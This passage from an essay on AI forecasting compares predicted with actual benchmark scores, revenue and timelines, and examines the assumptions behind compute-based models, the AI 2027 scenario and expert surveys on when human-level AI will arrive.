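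| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software task AI completes with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
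| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest) | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
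| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest) | about 0.6% |

Most of the errors are underestimates, but some are overestimates. The AI Digest's forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and far too much public concern. Todd thinks his revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may prove too high. He also finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

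Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the AI Digest's survey listed the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the starting figure by two or three. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

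Todd blames his low benchmark forecasts on two habits that other forecasters probably share. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend, but it didn't. He also expected scores to rise by fixed amounts, when a steady rate of progress tends to multiply low scores. A benchmark score that has just gone from 2% to 4% is therefore more likely, once it reaches 10%, to rise to 20% than to 12% over a similar period.

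This record is limited evidence of forecasting skill, partly because the results depend on when the forecasts are judged. Forecasters judged after 18 months of fast progress will look too pessimistic, just as the 2016 respondents looked excellent in 2023. Also, a forecast of 2054 can be proved too late before that year, but it can't be proved too early until 2054 has passed. A tally made in 2026 will therefore include long-range forecasts that were too pessimistic and leave out any that were too optimistic. This doesn't excuse the short-range misses, such as those on FrontierMath, because those forecasts could have been proved wrong in either direction.

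### The assumptions in the models

Compute modellers publish their inputs, so they can check their work in a way that survey respondents can't. Cotra's 2020 assumptions about spending, hardware prices and algorithms implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later data show it growing 10.7-fold. From 2020 to 2026, her rate gives about 3.3 orders of magnitude of growth and the measured rate gives about 6.2. Growing by 6.2 orders of magnitude would take about 11 years at her rate, so effective compute in 2026 is roughly where her assumptions would have put it in 2031.

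Alexander notes that in 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date partly because she had overestimated what compute cost in 2020. Starting from too high a price makes every later training run look more expensive than it is.

Spending matters most for the late part of a model's curve, where spending reaches a ceiling. In some of Epoch AI's simulations, a company never spends more than about 0.01% of world output on a training run. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so that ceiling is a little over $10 billion. Two companies with combined revenue of $100 billion could probably pay for a run of that size, so the lowest ceilings look too low. Removing them would reduce the chance of a very late arrival but move the median of 2029 much less.

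Newer models depend on inputs that are harder to measure than the price of a chip. One is the "coding uplift" in the AI Futures Project's model, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and an internal survey at Anthropic with an average of 4. Both are probably biased. METR thinks that people who find AI useful were less willing to take part in its study, and Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their own product helps them.

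The model's date depends heavily on which of those figures is used. In the simple version of the model, Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 leads to an Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.04, which he treats as about the lowest plausible value, moves it to spring 2030. Uncertainty about this quantity, which researchers should be able to measure today, could therefore make the model's date about eight months too late or two years too early.

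### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario follows the path its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. Todd points out that their most likely dates were earlier than their median dates, which is common when a project has more ways to run late than early.

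In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with events and estimated that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as the scenario's. At that pace, an event set 24 months after publication in the scenario would happen after 27 to 34 months. They were grading their own work, but some of the figures are easy to check. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate that month at around $65 billion.

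In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't conflict with the August figure, because that figure is an average over many kinds of prediction and the November figure covers only the research speedup. But the speedup is the most important prediction for the scenario's later dates, since nearly everything in its second half depends on AI speeding up AI research.

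A scenario can also match events for a while and still go wrong. Most of the predictions forecasters can check so far cover the period before automated research, when extending recent trends was a good method. The feedback loop that leads to superintelligence in *AI 2027* has barely begun.

### Accurate inputs and accurate dates

A compute-based forecast of advanced AI depends on how much compute will be available and how much the system will need. Nobody can measure the second amount until somebody builds the system. Cotra could have predicted every price and budget correctly and still been decades off if transformative AI needs a thousand times more compute than she thought, or needs something other than compute.

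Since 2020, developers have reached the level of effective compute that Cotra's assumptions implied for 2031 without building transformative AI. This result counts against the lowest values in her range for the compute required. But it rules out only a small part of that range, because her model gave only a modest chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, let alone 2031.

Epoch AI's 2023 model is easier to test because its dates were so early. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2029, which implies about 20% by 2026. Even the AI Futures Project's forecasters don't expect a superhuman AI researcher before 2027, so transformative AI presumably won't arrive by 2026. Ruling out that 20% moves the median to the year in which the original curve reaches 60%, which is the 20% plus half of the remaining 80%. Linear interpolation between the known points gives about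 2034, though the true curve probably reaches 60% a year or two earlier.

The same adjustment applies to the survey. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI nearly a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and removing that probability moves their median from 2047 to the early 2050s. Both dates move roughly five years later, so the gap between them stays about the same. This calculation uses only the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived yet. Most other developments since 2023 have led forecasters to move their dates earlier.

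### Computer work, physical work and jobs

The researchers' worst errors were about work that people do on a screen or on paper. These errors are good evidence that survey dates for cognitive work are too late, but it's hard to say by how many years. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems, and it took three, about a seventh as long. Their other forecasts may not be wrong by the same proportion, but if they were, the 24-year wait they expected for HLMI would end in 2027, the same year as the modellers' latest date for a superhuman AI researcher.

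That agreement is weak evidence. The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics, where AI can practise against an automatic checker. Researchers also predicted the order of the 2022 tasks so badly that early success on one is little help in predicting when the next will come. A smaller correction seems reasonable for tasks like writing a machine-learning paper, for which the 2023 respondents gave a date of 2042.

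HLMI also requires AI to do the hardest task, whichever that turns out to be. In 2023 researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem in 2050, three years after their date for HLMI. AI has now solved one, which removes one of the tasks that looked most likely to delay HLMI, and respondents might give a noticeably earlier date if surveyed again. LEAP surveyed its experts about AGI in April and May 2026, before either Millennium problem was solved.

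For physical work, the limited evidence so far suggests that the forecasts were too early rather than too late. In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021 or 2022, but by 2023 none could. The forecast dates for wiring a house and doing a surgeon's whole job have not yet arrived. FAOL depends on these jobs as much as on office work, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a poor reason to change its forecast date of 2116. The way the survey asks about occupations gives better reasons to doubt that date.

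AI has had no large effect on output or employment, and people who expect advanced AI late sometimes cite this as evidence. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect by 2026. The lack of one is also evidence about adoption, which AI Impacts tells its respondents to ignore for both HLMI and FAOL.

Employment could still become useful evidence. Companies have a strong reason to buy a machine that does a job better and more cheaply than a person, so most such machines should be in use before long. Flat employment figures in 2026 are compatible with almost any date for advanced AI. If they are still flat in 2032, that will be strong evidence against forecasts that AI would take over office work in 2028.
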